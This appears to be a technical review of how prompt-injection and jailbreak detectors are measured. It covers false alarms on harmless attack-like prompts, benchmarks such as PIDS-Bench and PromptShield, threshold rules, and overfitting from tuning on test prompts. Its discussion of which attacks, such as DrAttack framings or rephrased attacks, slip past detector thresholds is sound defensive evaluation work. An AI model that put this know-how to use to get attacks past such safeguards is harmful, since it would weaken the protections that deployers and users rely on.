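Testers can only define slices for weaknesses they have thought of. Slice discovery instead looks for patterns in the errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) first converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. It then clusters the inputs by embedding, true label and model prediction together, so that a cluster tends to contain similar inputs with similar errors. Finally, it generates a short description of each cluster.

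*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) argues that the errors in a slice should have the same cause. Its method represents each test example by the training examples that influenced the model's prediction, then groups these representations with K-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of K cluster centers. In a detector test, this could group missed attacks that look different but were caused by the same mislabeled training texts.

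Such methods find only some weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the slices in 36% of the cases, and earlier methods did so in at most 23%. Results on text prompts could be better or worse.

People can also misread the clusters. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs to 15 computer-science students and asked them to describe where an image model was failing. The researchers found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object. Only 70 of the 136 (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for clusters from Domino, 49% for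 clusters from another algorithm and 35% for random selections of errors.

A description was no more likely to be correct when many photographs fitted it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms look for groups with many errors. A cluster of missed attacks written as poems, for example, may leave out all the poems that the detector caught. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovery as a source of hypotheses and checks them on complete slices. In this example, the tester would measure the detection rate on every poem in the test set or, better, on a fresh batch of poems.

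### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Slices of harmless text deserve as much attention as slices of attacks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives an example from XSTest, a set of prompts for testing false alarms, in which a student asks how not to "bomb" a test. The paper's detector had a false positive rate (FPR) of 4% on XSTest. In agents, false alarms often come from documents. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a combination of defenses had an FPR of 5.7% on harmless retrieved texts, and most of the errors involved instruction-like language, such as technical documentation about system commands.

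Li and colleagues measured how much of this over-flagging comes from particular words. They ran five detectors on 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts and on the 113 NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words each. Then they removed the trigger words and ran the detectors again.

| Detector | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, three trigger words | FPR, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
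| Protect AI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues interpret the last column as causal evidence that trigger words drive the detectors' decisions. The evidence is good for Protect AI's detector, because removing a few words more than halved its false alarms. The evidence is mixed for the others. Lakera Guard still flagged nearly half of the prompts without those words, five times its rate on ordinary prompts, so something else about these machine-written sentences must have caused the flags. Removing the words changed the deepset detector's verdict on a net total of one prompt. It also flagged about two thirds of ordinary prompts, so its false alarms are not limited to prompts with trigger words.

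Two newer guard models, ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard (the detector presented in *Safety Reconstructed*), raised no false alarms on the 339 prompts in NotInject. The upper end of the Wilson interval for each model's false positive rate is about 1.1%. A rate this low is useful only if the model also detects a high proportion of injections.

### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to measure both kinds of error on the same detectors, and they tested seven. They trained three themselves on the benchmark's training texts: a logistic regression on word and word-pair frequencies, a fine-tuned DistilBERT (a small general-purpose language model) and a fine-tuned DeBERTa. They trained each of these five times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, and averaged the results. Two others were released injection detectors, one from Protect AI and one from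 a project called DeBERTa-PI. The last two, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, have other or broader purposes.

They froze the data before testing and published checksums, so that anyone can detect a later change. They also kept all rewordings of a prompt in the same split. In addition to the ordinary test split, the benchmark has five stress sets:

- 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, of which 872 come from public corpora and 600 were written for the benchmark;
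- 2,000 texts about medicine, law, finance and code, half of them attacks;
- 1,998 texts made by reformatting 333 harmless prompts and 333 attacks in three ways;
- 405 attacks with altered or invisible characters;
- 2,297 texts for comparing six attack families.

A topic filter selected the 872 public prompts because they mention subjects such as security, system prompts or instructions. The selection didn't use detector results, so the set was not built from known errors. One researcher reviewed 200 of the 1,472 harmless prompts and confirmed 197 as harmless. A second reviewer, who hadn't seen the first one's labels, disagreed about only one. Mislabeled attacks therefore can't explain high false-positive rates on this set. The first reviewer considered only 129 of the 200 to be about security or AI, so "security-related" is a loose description.

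| Detector | F1, ordinary test | FPR, public security-related prompts | FPR, prompts written for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Protect AI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

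The fine-tuned DeBERTa had the highest F1 on the ordinary test and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts there. But it flagged nearly a third of the security-related prompts from public corpora (95% interval 28.8% to 34.2%).

Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes over-flagging, because the two detectors with a broader scope flagged fewer of the 1,472 prompts than the three that Shire and Kim trained. The slices only partly support this. Protect AI's detector is also trained on injections, yet it had the lowest false-positive rate on the public prompts. The comparison is also rough, because the released detectors ran at their default settings and had been trained on different data.

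The word-frequency model mistakes harmless prompts for attacks because words such as "disregard", "system" and "tool" push its score toward "attack". It gave a score of 0.850 to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. The two neural detectors make similar errors, but the researchers did not examine what these detectors had learned.

To separate the effect of wording from that of source, Shire and Kim marked the public prompts that contain explicit instruction-like constructions, such as "act as a". DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the marked prompts and 24.7% of the others. A gap between marked and unmarked prompts remained within a single source, so differences between the corpora do not fully explain it. Source had a smaller effect of its own. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and 4.7% of those from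 Dolly. The Dolly slice has only 68 prompts, so its rate corresponds to about three errors.

Reformatting made over-flagging worse. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of harmless prompts when they were wrapped in JSON (a common data format), 79.6% when they were padded with other text, and 91.8% when they had a prefix that imitates a system prompt. All of these prompts resembled attacks before the changes, and Shire and Kim warn that the prefix may turn a borderline prompt into something closer to a real injection.

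Slicing by attack family, however, revealed no serious weakness. DeBERTa detected between 95.8% and 100% of the attacks in each of the six families. But the attacks came from the same sources as the training data, and the same language model had written many of the examples in two of the families. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how well DeBERTa would detect new attack families.

The subject slices show how one average can combine opposite failures. DistilBERT's results at a threshold of 0.5, with 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts per subject, were as follows:

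| Subject | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% |
| All four | 85.7% | 7.4% |

The detector works well on medicine and finance, but it misses more than half of the attacks in code and wrongly flags a quarter of the legal texts. A programming assistant that used it would let many attacks through, while a law firm would get many false alarms. From the bottom row alone, a reader might think the detector made some of both errors in every subject. The legal figure also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points, so a developer who trained this detector once could get a much better or much worse result. A language model wrote the attacks in the vocabulary of each subject, and real attacks hidden in code may be easier or harder to catch.

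### Can a different threshold fix the false alarms?

If the wrongly flagged prompts scored just above the threshold, raising it slightly would let them through. Shire and Kim swept the threshold from 0 to 1 for each detector they had trained, looking for a setting with an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and an FPR of at most 10% on the security-related prompts from public corpora. They found none for any of the three detectors in any training run. Among settings that met the F1 requirement, the lowest FPR averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the word-frequency model. The lowest FPR in any single run was 12.3%, for DistilBERT.

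The scores explain why. In one training run of DeBERTa, 62.8% of the 1,472 harmless prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. At least 86% of the false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 therefore scored 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would prevent false alarms on at most about 5% of the harmless prompts.

A threshold splits the scores at one point and cannot change their order. If a harmless question about security scores 0.97 and a real attack scores 0.95, every threshold that lets the question through also lets the attack through. Rescaling the scores to better match real probabilities doesn't help either if their order stays the same. Shire and Kim tried one such method, and the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 did not change.

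A developer can reduce these false alarms by accepting more missed attacks. When Shire and Kim chose DistilBERT's threshold using the labels of the harmless stress set, they could bring the FPR on that set below 10%, but the detector then caught only 78.9% of the attacks in the ordinary test. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application. To reduce one error without increasing the other, a developer has to change how the detector ranks texts, by using different training data, different inputs or another model. Shire and Kim tried retraining with extra harmless prompts, with mixed results.

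F1 on the ordinary test was little help in choosing a threshold. The thresholds that maximized DeBERTa's F1 on the validation texts ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five training runs, yet they gave almost the same F1 on the test. Very few of the ordinary texts had intermediate scores, so moving the threshold across most of the range changed hardly any decisions.

These stress sets do not estimate how many prompts a detector would wrongly block in ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim selected or wrote the harmless prompts because they resemble attacks, and the cost in practice depends on how common such prompts are. If a share *s* of an application's harmless prompts is like the public security-related set and the rest are like the harmless texts in the ordinary test, DeBERTa's overall FPR would be

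FPR = 0.314*s* + 0.012(1 − *s*)

This gives about 1.5% if 1% of prompts are security-related, about 4% if 10% are, and about 16% in a support tool for security staff, where half might be.

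## How is the threshold set from misclassified prompts?

Developers choose a threshold from the same labeled prompts and the same errors that they study in slices. A typical round of tuning has six steps:

1. Run the detector on a labeled calibration set and save every score.
2. Pick a starting threshold, often 0.5, and list the missed attacks and the false alarms.
3. Sort both lists by score and note which slice each prompt belongs to.
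4. Read the errors, starting with those closest to the threshold, and correct any wrong labels.
5. Move the threshold and count both kinds of error again, overall and in each slice.
6. Once the counts satisfy a rule chosen in advance, freeze the threshold and measure the detector on fresh prompts.

The fifth step takes seconds because developers already have the scores. In the fourth step, if developers recheck only the errors, every label they correct makes the detector look better, so they should also recheck a sample of the prompts it got right.

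### Which errors can a threshold repair?

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 harmless prompts and 200 attacks, with these invented results:

| Score | Attacks | Harmless prompts | Harmless prompts per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 140 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 30 | 7 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 20 | 48 | 2.4 |
| Below 0.05 | 10 | 940 | 94 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives 5 false alarms and 60 misses. Lowering it to 0.2 catches 30 more attacks and adds only 7 false alarms. Lowering it to 0.05 catches another 20 attacks but adds 48 false alarms. The remaining 10 attacks score in the same range as 940 harmless prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them all could flag nearly every prompt.

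Moving the threshold to correct an error misclassifies any texts of the other class that score in between. Errors near the threshold can usually be corrected with the fewest new errors, but this depends on how the other class scores. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Lowering it to catch an attack that scores 0.1 adds few false positives if almost all harmless prompts score below 0.01. Catching an attack that scores 0.45 adds hundreds of false positives if that many harmless prompts score between 0.45 and 0.5.

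Confident errors are common in released detectors. Biswas set a threshold for each of three detectors and calculated what the study calls severity:

S = average of (1 − *p*) over the missed attacks

Here *p* is the detector's score for the attack. S was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to calculate it, so the missed attacks scored about 0.01 or less on average. Lowering a threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would catch few of them. S depends partly on the threshold, because every miss scores below it, so a very low threshold guarantees a high S.

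Reading the misclassified prompts can also reveal causes of error other than the threshold. The detector in *JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes eight altered copies of a prompt, sends them to the language model and flags the prompt if the answers differ too much. It relies on the observation that small changes often break an attack. But some harmless requests, such as asking for Telegram group names, get a different answer every time. Any threshold high enough to let those requests through would also let through attacks whose answers differ by the same amount.

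Most of JailGuard's errors on text had another cause. The detector picks at random among three ways of altering a prompt, and in these cases at least one of them would have given the right verdict on its own. Counting these cases as correct would raise its accuracy from 86.14% to 95.89%. That is an upper limit, since nobody knows in advance which alteration suits which prompt, but it suggests that better alterations would help more than a better threshold.

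### Rules for choosing a threshold

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates how well a detector ranks prompts from how well it decides which to block under a limit on false alarms. The decisions depend on the threshold, and developers mostly use one of four rules to set it. The example gives the following results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | FPR | Detection rate | F1 |
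|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 60 | 0.5% | 70% | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 30 | 1.2% | 85% | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 10 | 6.0% | 95% | 0.84 |

The simplest rule is to keep the default threshold of 0.5, which picks whichever of the two labels has the higher probability. Jacob and colleagues point out that this treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad.

Another common rule is to maximize F1, which picks 0.2 in the example. F1 can also be written as

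F1 = 2TP / (number of attacks + number of flagged texts)

Flagging one more text that has a probability *p* of being an attack adds, on average, 2*p* to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises if *p* is more than half the current F1. In the example, 30 of the 37 texts that score between 0.2 and 0.5 are attacks (81%), so flagging them raises F1. Only 20 of the 68 texts in the next range down are attacks (29%), which is less than half the F1 of 0.89, so flagging them as well would lower F1.

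At an F1 of 0.89, the rule flags a text only if the probability of an attack is above about 45%, which treats a miss as only about 1.25 times as bad as a false alarm. Few developers would choose that ratio deliberately. The result also depends on the mix of texts in the calibration set, where one in six is an attack. With the same error rates but one attack per 1,000 prompts, F1 would be 0.21 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.12 at 0.2 and 0.03 at 0.05, so the rule would pick 0.5.

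A weighted version lets the developer favor precision or the detection rate. *AlignTree* (2025), which presents a defense against jailbreaks, uses it to choose a threshold for each of nine language models:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × detection rate / (β² × precision + detection rate)

With β = 1, the Fβ score is F1. Raising β puts more weight on the detection rate and less on precision. In the example, β = 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.5 and β = 2 gives 0.05. The developer still has to choose β, which is hard to translate into how much harm an error does.

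Thresholds chosen by F1 can also vary widely between training runs, as DeBERTa's did in PIDS-Bench. Shire and Kim got thresholds between 0.112 and 0.664 for DistilBERT, but 0.518 every time for the word-frequency model. They warn against comparing the error rates of detectors with tuned thresholds to those of detectors with default thresholds, because the threshold alone may explain a difference.

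A false-positive budget works differently because it uses only the harmless prompts. The developer decides what share α of harmless prompts the detector may flag and sets the threshold *t* at the matching quantile of their scores:

*t* = (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores

With 1,000 harmless prompts and a false-alarm budget of 1%, the detector may flag at most ten of them. Of the three thresholds in the table, only 0.5 meets this budget, since 0.2 gives 12 false alarms. A finer search would put the threshold just above the eleventh-highest harmless score, between 0.2 and 0.5. That threshold would probably catch some of the 30 attacks that score in this range. If several harmless prompts have the same score, there may be no threshold that flags exactly ten.

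A threshold set from attack prompts alone can block most harmless prompts. One of the defenses that Zhang and colleagues compared with JailGuard flagged prompts by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Following earlier work, they set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the harmful requests in AdvBench. The defense then caught 99.43% of attacks but let only 5.77% of harmless prompts through. Checking the threshold against the scores of harmless prompts would have revealed the problem before the test.

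The last rule minimizes expected cost. Let *c*_FP be the cost of a false alarm and *c*_FN the cost of a missed attack. If a text has a probability *p* of being an attack, letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × *c*_FN, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag any text whose probability *p* of being an attack is above about 1%. This requires *p* to be calibrated for the application's own traffic, meaning that about 1% of the texts there with a *p* of 0.01 are attacks. Raw scores are rarely calibrated. In the example, 81% of the calibration texts that score between 0.2 and 0.5 are attacks. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of texts with those scores would be attacks.

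A developer with uncalibrated scores can calculate the cost from the error rates. With π as the share of attacks, D as the detection rate and F as the FPR,

expected cost per prompt = π(1 − D)*c*_FN + (1 − π)F*c*_FP

The next table applies this to 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. It gives costs in units of one false alarm, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed attacks | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
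|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 500 | 30 | **800** | 3,500 | 30,500 |
| 0.2 | 1,199 | 15 | 1,349 | **2,699** | 16,199 |
| 0.05 | 5,994 | 5 | 6,044 | 6,494 | **10,994** |

The best threshold is therefore 0.5, 0.2 or 0.05, depending on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Few developers know this ratio exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough, since 0.2 is the best of the three whenever a miss is between about 47 and 480 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than about seven times as bad, running no detector does less harm than using any of these thresholds.

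### How many harmless prompts does a low budget need?

A low FPR depends on a handful of unusual harmless prompts, so a developer needs a large harmless set to measure it. Tehabsim and colleagues, in one setup, used 200 Dolly prompts to set thresholds for FPR budgets of 1% and 5%. With 200 prompts, a 1% budget allows two false alarms, so the threshold depends on the two highest scores, and one odd prompt can change it a lot. The threshold for the 5% budget is less sensitive to a single prompt because it depends on the ten highest scores. Biswas set thresholds for a 1% budget from the 399 harmless deepset prompts, so they depend on about four prompts.

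Even if the calibration prompts are a random sample of the application's traffic, the true FPR can differ from the budget by chance. When a developer uses 200 prompts to set the threshold for a 1% budget, the true FPR will lie between about 0.1% and 2.8% in 95% of cases. With 2,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.6% to 1.5%.

If a detector's true FPR is F, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent harmless prompts is (1 − F)^*n*. For F = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its FPR is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, so a test with no false alarms on 300 prompts rules out only rates above about 1%.

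### PromptShield and very low false-positive rates

PromptShield (Jacob et al., January 2025) made low false-positive rates (FPRs) the main measure of a prompt-injection detector. Jacob and colleagues knew of no earlier work on such detectors that chose thresholds to meet a target FPR. They were concerned about the base-rate problem, which is most severe for a company that provides a model to many customers and scans all of their requests. Much of that traffic is ordinary chatbot conversation, which they treat as free of prompt injections because users are unlikely to attack themselves. Every flag on these conversations therefore counts as a false alarm.

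Their benchmark therefore contains two kinds of text. The conversational texts are all harmless and come from chat logs and collections of standalone instructions. The application texts combine an instruction with data to process, as a summarizing program would, and some of the data contain an injection. The researchers generated most of the injections from four published templates and added prompts from HackAPrompt and another attack framework. They took the training and evaluation texts from different collections and used different linking phrases in the templates for each set, so that a detector could not succeed by memorizing the phrases.

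The detectors were trained on up to 20,000 texts and tested on about 24,000. The target false positive rates for each detector were 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%, and a threshold was accepted if its actual rate was within 25% of the target.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
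| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | none |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| FMOPS | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Protect AI, second version | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | none |

"None" means no threshold below 1.0 met the target. This happens when too many harmless texts score at or very close to the maximum.

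The best detector caught 94.8% of attacks when its threshold allowed it to flag one harmless text in 100 (a 1% false-positive rate), but less than half when it could flag only one in 2,000. A provider would not expect this drop from the detector's AUROC of 0.998 alone. Prompt Guard's AUROC is also well above InjecGuard's, although InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

Prompt Guard's results show that adjusting the threshold helps little when harmless texts have extreme scores. At a threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks with an FPR of 2.9%. Lowering the FPR to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, which reduced the detection rate to 12.8%. A developer who saves scores to three decimal places could not set that threshold, because 0.99988 would be stored as 1.000.

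The gap between PromptShield and the older detectors is partly due to the test, because only PromptShield trained on injections made from the same four templates as many of the evaluation attacks. The lowest FPR, 0.05%, is also imprecise. It corresponds to fewer than 12 false alarms, since some of the 24,000 evaluation texts are attacks. Jacob and colleagues report that results at extremely low FPRs varied with the choice of validation texts.

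They also set the thresholds on the evaluation texts, which tends to make results look better than they are. They write that they should have used the validation texts, and they recommend that later work do so.

Their own validation set, with about 1,000 texts, roughly half of them harmless, would have been too small for this. A 1% budget would have allowed five false alarms, and a single false alarm would have put the FPR at 0.2%, above the two lowest targets. To set a threshold for a 0.05% budget with at least ten harmless scores above it, a developer needs at least 20,000 harmless calibration texts.

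### One threshold or several?

A developer can set one threshold for all traffic or a separate one for each slice. Separate thresholds make sense when the harm from errors or the share of attacks differs between slices. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms and the detector in the example has the same error rates on emails and chat messages. If one email in 100 and one chat message in 10,000 are attacks, the least harmful of the three thresholds is 0.05 for emails and 0.5 for chat messages. Microsoft Azure similarly advises filtering third-party content more strictly than user prompts.

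Separate thresholds can also help when the same threshold gives different FPRs in different slices. Jacob and colleagues chose thresholds for their main detector on the application texts and applied them to the conversations. The threshold with a 1% FPR on application texts flagged 1.61% of conversations, and the one with a 0.5% FPR flagged 1.03%. A provider that wants an FPR of at most 1% on both would need a higher threshold for conversations.

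But each new threshold needs its own calibration data. If a developer divides 1,000 harmless prompts equally among ten languages, each language gets only 100, so a threshold that allows 1% false positives depends on a single score. One shared threshold may be better until each slice has enough prompts.

The software also has to identify a prompt's slice when the prompt arrives. It can usually determine whether the text came from a user or an email, as well as its length and language. It can't identify the attack family, because it hasn't yet determined whether the text is an attack.

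Reflex-Guard (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) is a small detector with a default threshold of 0.25. At that threshold, it caught all the test attacks from two families but none of the 60 from a third, DrAttack, which presents harmful requests in a harmless-looking frame. It caught 33% of the DrAttack prompts at a threshold of 0.06, 58% at 0.05, 75% at 0.04 and 100% at 0.03. The researchers therefore propose applying a threshold of 0.03 to prompts that contain phrases typical of DrAttack, such as "for educational purposes", and keeping 0.25 for all others.

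Lowering the threshold for a particular attack can work only if somebody has already studied that attack. The developer needs examples of it to find the lower threshold and a recognizable pattern to know when to use it. A new attack with equally low scores but different phrasing would be checked against the default threshold and get through.

The lower threshold would also apply to students and researchers who use the same phrases for honest reasons. If a share *s* of harmless prompts contains the pattern and the detector flags a share F_low of those at the lower threshold, the overall FPR is

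FPR = *s* × F_low + (1 − *s*) × F_default

where F_default is its rate on the other harmless prompts. If 2% of harmless prompts contain the pattern and the detector flags 20% of them, this slice alone adds 0.4 percentage points, a large part of a 1% budget. To estimate F_low, a developer needs harmless prompts that contain those phrases.

Ahmed and colleagues report two results that can't both be true of the same detector on the same prompts. At a threshold of 0.03, they report no false alarms on 2,000 general harmless prompts. At 0.25, they report a precision of about 95%, which implies that the detector flagged roughly 5% of harmless prompts, and lowering a threshold can't remove false alarms. If the 0.03 result were right, they could use that threshold for every prompt and wouldn't need a separate one. They also appear to have chosen 0.03 using the same 60 attacks on which they report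 100% detection, so that figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch other DrAttack prompts.

A developer can apply a single threshold without first identifying the type of attack. Zhang and colleagues used one threshold for all text inputs to JailGuard, chosen on a random 70% of their data. JailGuard detected more than 70% of attacks in ten of twelve text attack types, but it also flagged about 14% of harmless prompts. They calculated these rates on the whole dataset, including the 70% used to choose the threshold. To catch more attacks of a type that the detector often misses, a developer with a single threshold has to lower it for all inputs and accept more false alarms.

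## Why does tuning on the test prompts inflate the score?

A detector can do better in a test than in use for three reasons. The developer may have tried many settings on the test prompts and kept the best (selection), the training data may have contained copies of the test prompts (leakage), or the attacks in use may differ in kind from those in the test. Selection and leakage make the score too high even as an estimate for new prompts from the same collections, but a careful tester can prevent both. New kinds of attack can defeat a detector even if its test had neither problem.

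### The best of twenty variants

Suppose a developer builds 20 variants of a detector and tests them on 50 prompts from some source. Each variant classifies 80% of all prompts from that source correctly, so a typical one gets 40 of the 50 right, but some get 43 or 45 right by luck. If the variants make their errors independently, the best one gets about 45 right on average, a score of 90%. On new prompts from that source, its score will go back to 80%, because it was never better than the others.

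With *k* variants of true accuracy *p* and *n* test prompts, the expected best score is roughly

best score ≈ *p* + *m*_k √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *m*_k is the average of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

| Variants tried | Best score, 50 prompts | Best score, 500 prompts | Best score, 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
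| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 86% | 82% | 81% |
| 20 | 90% | 83% | 81% |
| 100 | 93% | 84% | 81% |

Using a hundred times as many prompts cuts the inflation to about a tenth, while trying more variants raises it slowly. Real variants usually share training data and make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller than in the table. They also differ in true accuracy, so the winning score reflects some real improvement as well as luck. The two can only be separated by testing the winner on fresh prompts.

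Too much tuning can also make a classifier worse. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. On each dataset, they adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error. They measured this error by training on three quarters of the examples and testing on the remaining quarter, for each quarter in turn. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error, which they could estimate because they had generated the data, fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

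Cawley and Talbot found that such effects are often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. If the same holds for detectors, one may beat another only because its developers tuned it harder on the benchmark. But Cawley and Talbot's datasets were far smaller than most detector tests, and the effect shrinks as the data grow.

### Why a single threshold overfits little

Trying 500 thresholds on one detector carries much less risk of overfitting than trying 500 detectors. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the verdict only for prompts that score in between, so neighboring thresholds make nearly the same errors.

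The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured and true error rates for one class of prompts differ, at every threshold at once, by at most

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

*n* is the number of test prompts in that class. The error rate is the share missed for attacks and the false-positive rate (FPR) for harmless prompts. With 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is about 19 percentage points for 50 prompts, 6 for 500 and 2 for 5,000.

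The bound covers every threshold, so it covers the final one however the developer chose it. A developer who tunes only the threshold, using 5,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless prompts, will therefore overfit very little to the collections those prompts came from. The bound assumes that the prompts are independent, and it doesn't apply to prompts from other sources. It is also too loose for a strict false-positive limit, since an error of two percentage points is large when the target is 1%.

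In *GATE AI*, a vendor's report on its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) call choosing a threshold on the same prompts used for scoring "double-dipping". They acknowledge that it slightly overstates their results in some comparisons with competitors. The overstatement may be larger if the set is small or if the tuning involves a much more flexible choice than a threshold.

### Repeated changes to the detector

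Developers who read a detector's errors usually change more than the threshold. They add rules, reword the instructions for a model that acts as judge, or retrain on new examples. In an extreme case, if a detector got 1,000 of 5,000 test prompts wrong and the developer added a rule for the exact text of each one, its test score would rise from 80% to 100%, but its accuracy on new prompts would stay at 80%. Real rules are broader and some will catch new attacks, but a long list of them can fit a test set far more closely than one threshold can.

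People usually justify a holdout set, meaning labeled data kept out of training, by arguing that the detector does not depend on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how this argument fails when people reuse the set. Once a developer changes the detector in response to a result, the next version depends on the holdout set. They say this commonly happens when developers tune settings, choose features, decide when to stop training or build models to combine.

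Combining variants of a detector can inflate the score more than picking the best one. Suppose 1,000 variants guess at random on 5,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The best variant will score about 52%. But if the developer keeps the 500 or so variants that scored above 50%, their majority vote will score about 60% on the same prompts. On new prompts it will score 50%, because every variant is still guessing.

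Dwork and colleagues also give a counting argument for why a sequence of changes is riskier than a fixed list of variants. If a developer makes *k* changes and each depends on whether the last one improved the score, there are 2^*k* possible histories and up to that many final detectors. A guarantee that covers all of them is

ε = √((*k* ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2*n*)

With 5,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the error in the measured score is at most 4.2 percentage points after 20 such changes and 8.5 points after 100. For 20 variants fixed in advance, it is at most 2.6 points. The typical inflation is smaller. These limits assume that the developer learns only whether the score went up in each round, so they no longer apply if the developer reads the misclassified prompts.

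Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a measure, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm compares its value on the training data with its value on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst receives only a confirmation. If they differ too much, the analyst receives a figure with random noise added. This reveals so little about the holdout set that the analyst can use it to check a huge number of ideas, as long as they do not overfit too often. The guarantee requires independent examples from a single distribution. It would also no longer hold if a developer read the missed prompts, as is common, so the developer needs separate prompts for that.

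### GuardNet and its 50 prompts

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) present GuardNet, a detector that averages the scores of three small neural networks. Their own benchmark has 50 prompts written by a language model. GuardNet's F1 on it is about 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65.

Neves and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how they chose the 0.65 threshold. They say they calibrated it on a validation set, which they call a separate holdout set in one place. But they also describe 0.92 as the F1 score on the validation set, and according to a chart caption, the F1 scores are the highest values from a sweep of thresholds over the 50 benchmark prompts. They most likely used the same 50 prompts to choose the threshold and to measure the result, a practice they warn against in the same paper.

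They also used these prompts to make other choices. They report F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.92 on them for eight versions of the detector. One network they kept for the final ensemble had caught every jailbreak in the benchmark. The choice of components may therefore be fitted to these 50 prompts, as the threshold is.

We cannot tell from these figures how much of the gain is luck. With 50 prompts, at least one class has 25 or fewer, and for 25 prompts the bound on the error rate is 27 percentage points. A higher threshold could still be a real improvement if many harmless prompts score between 0.5 and 0.65. Neves and colleagues call the benchmark a feasibility probe and do not claim statistical significance.

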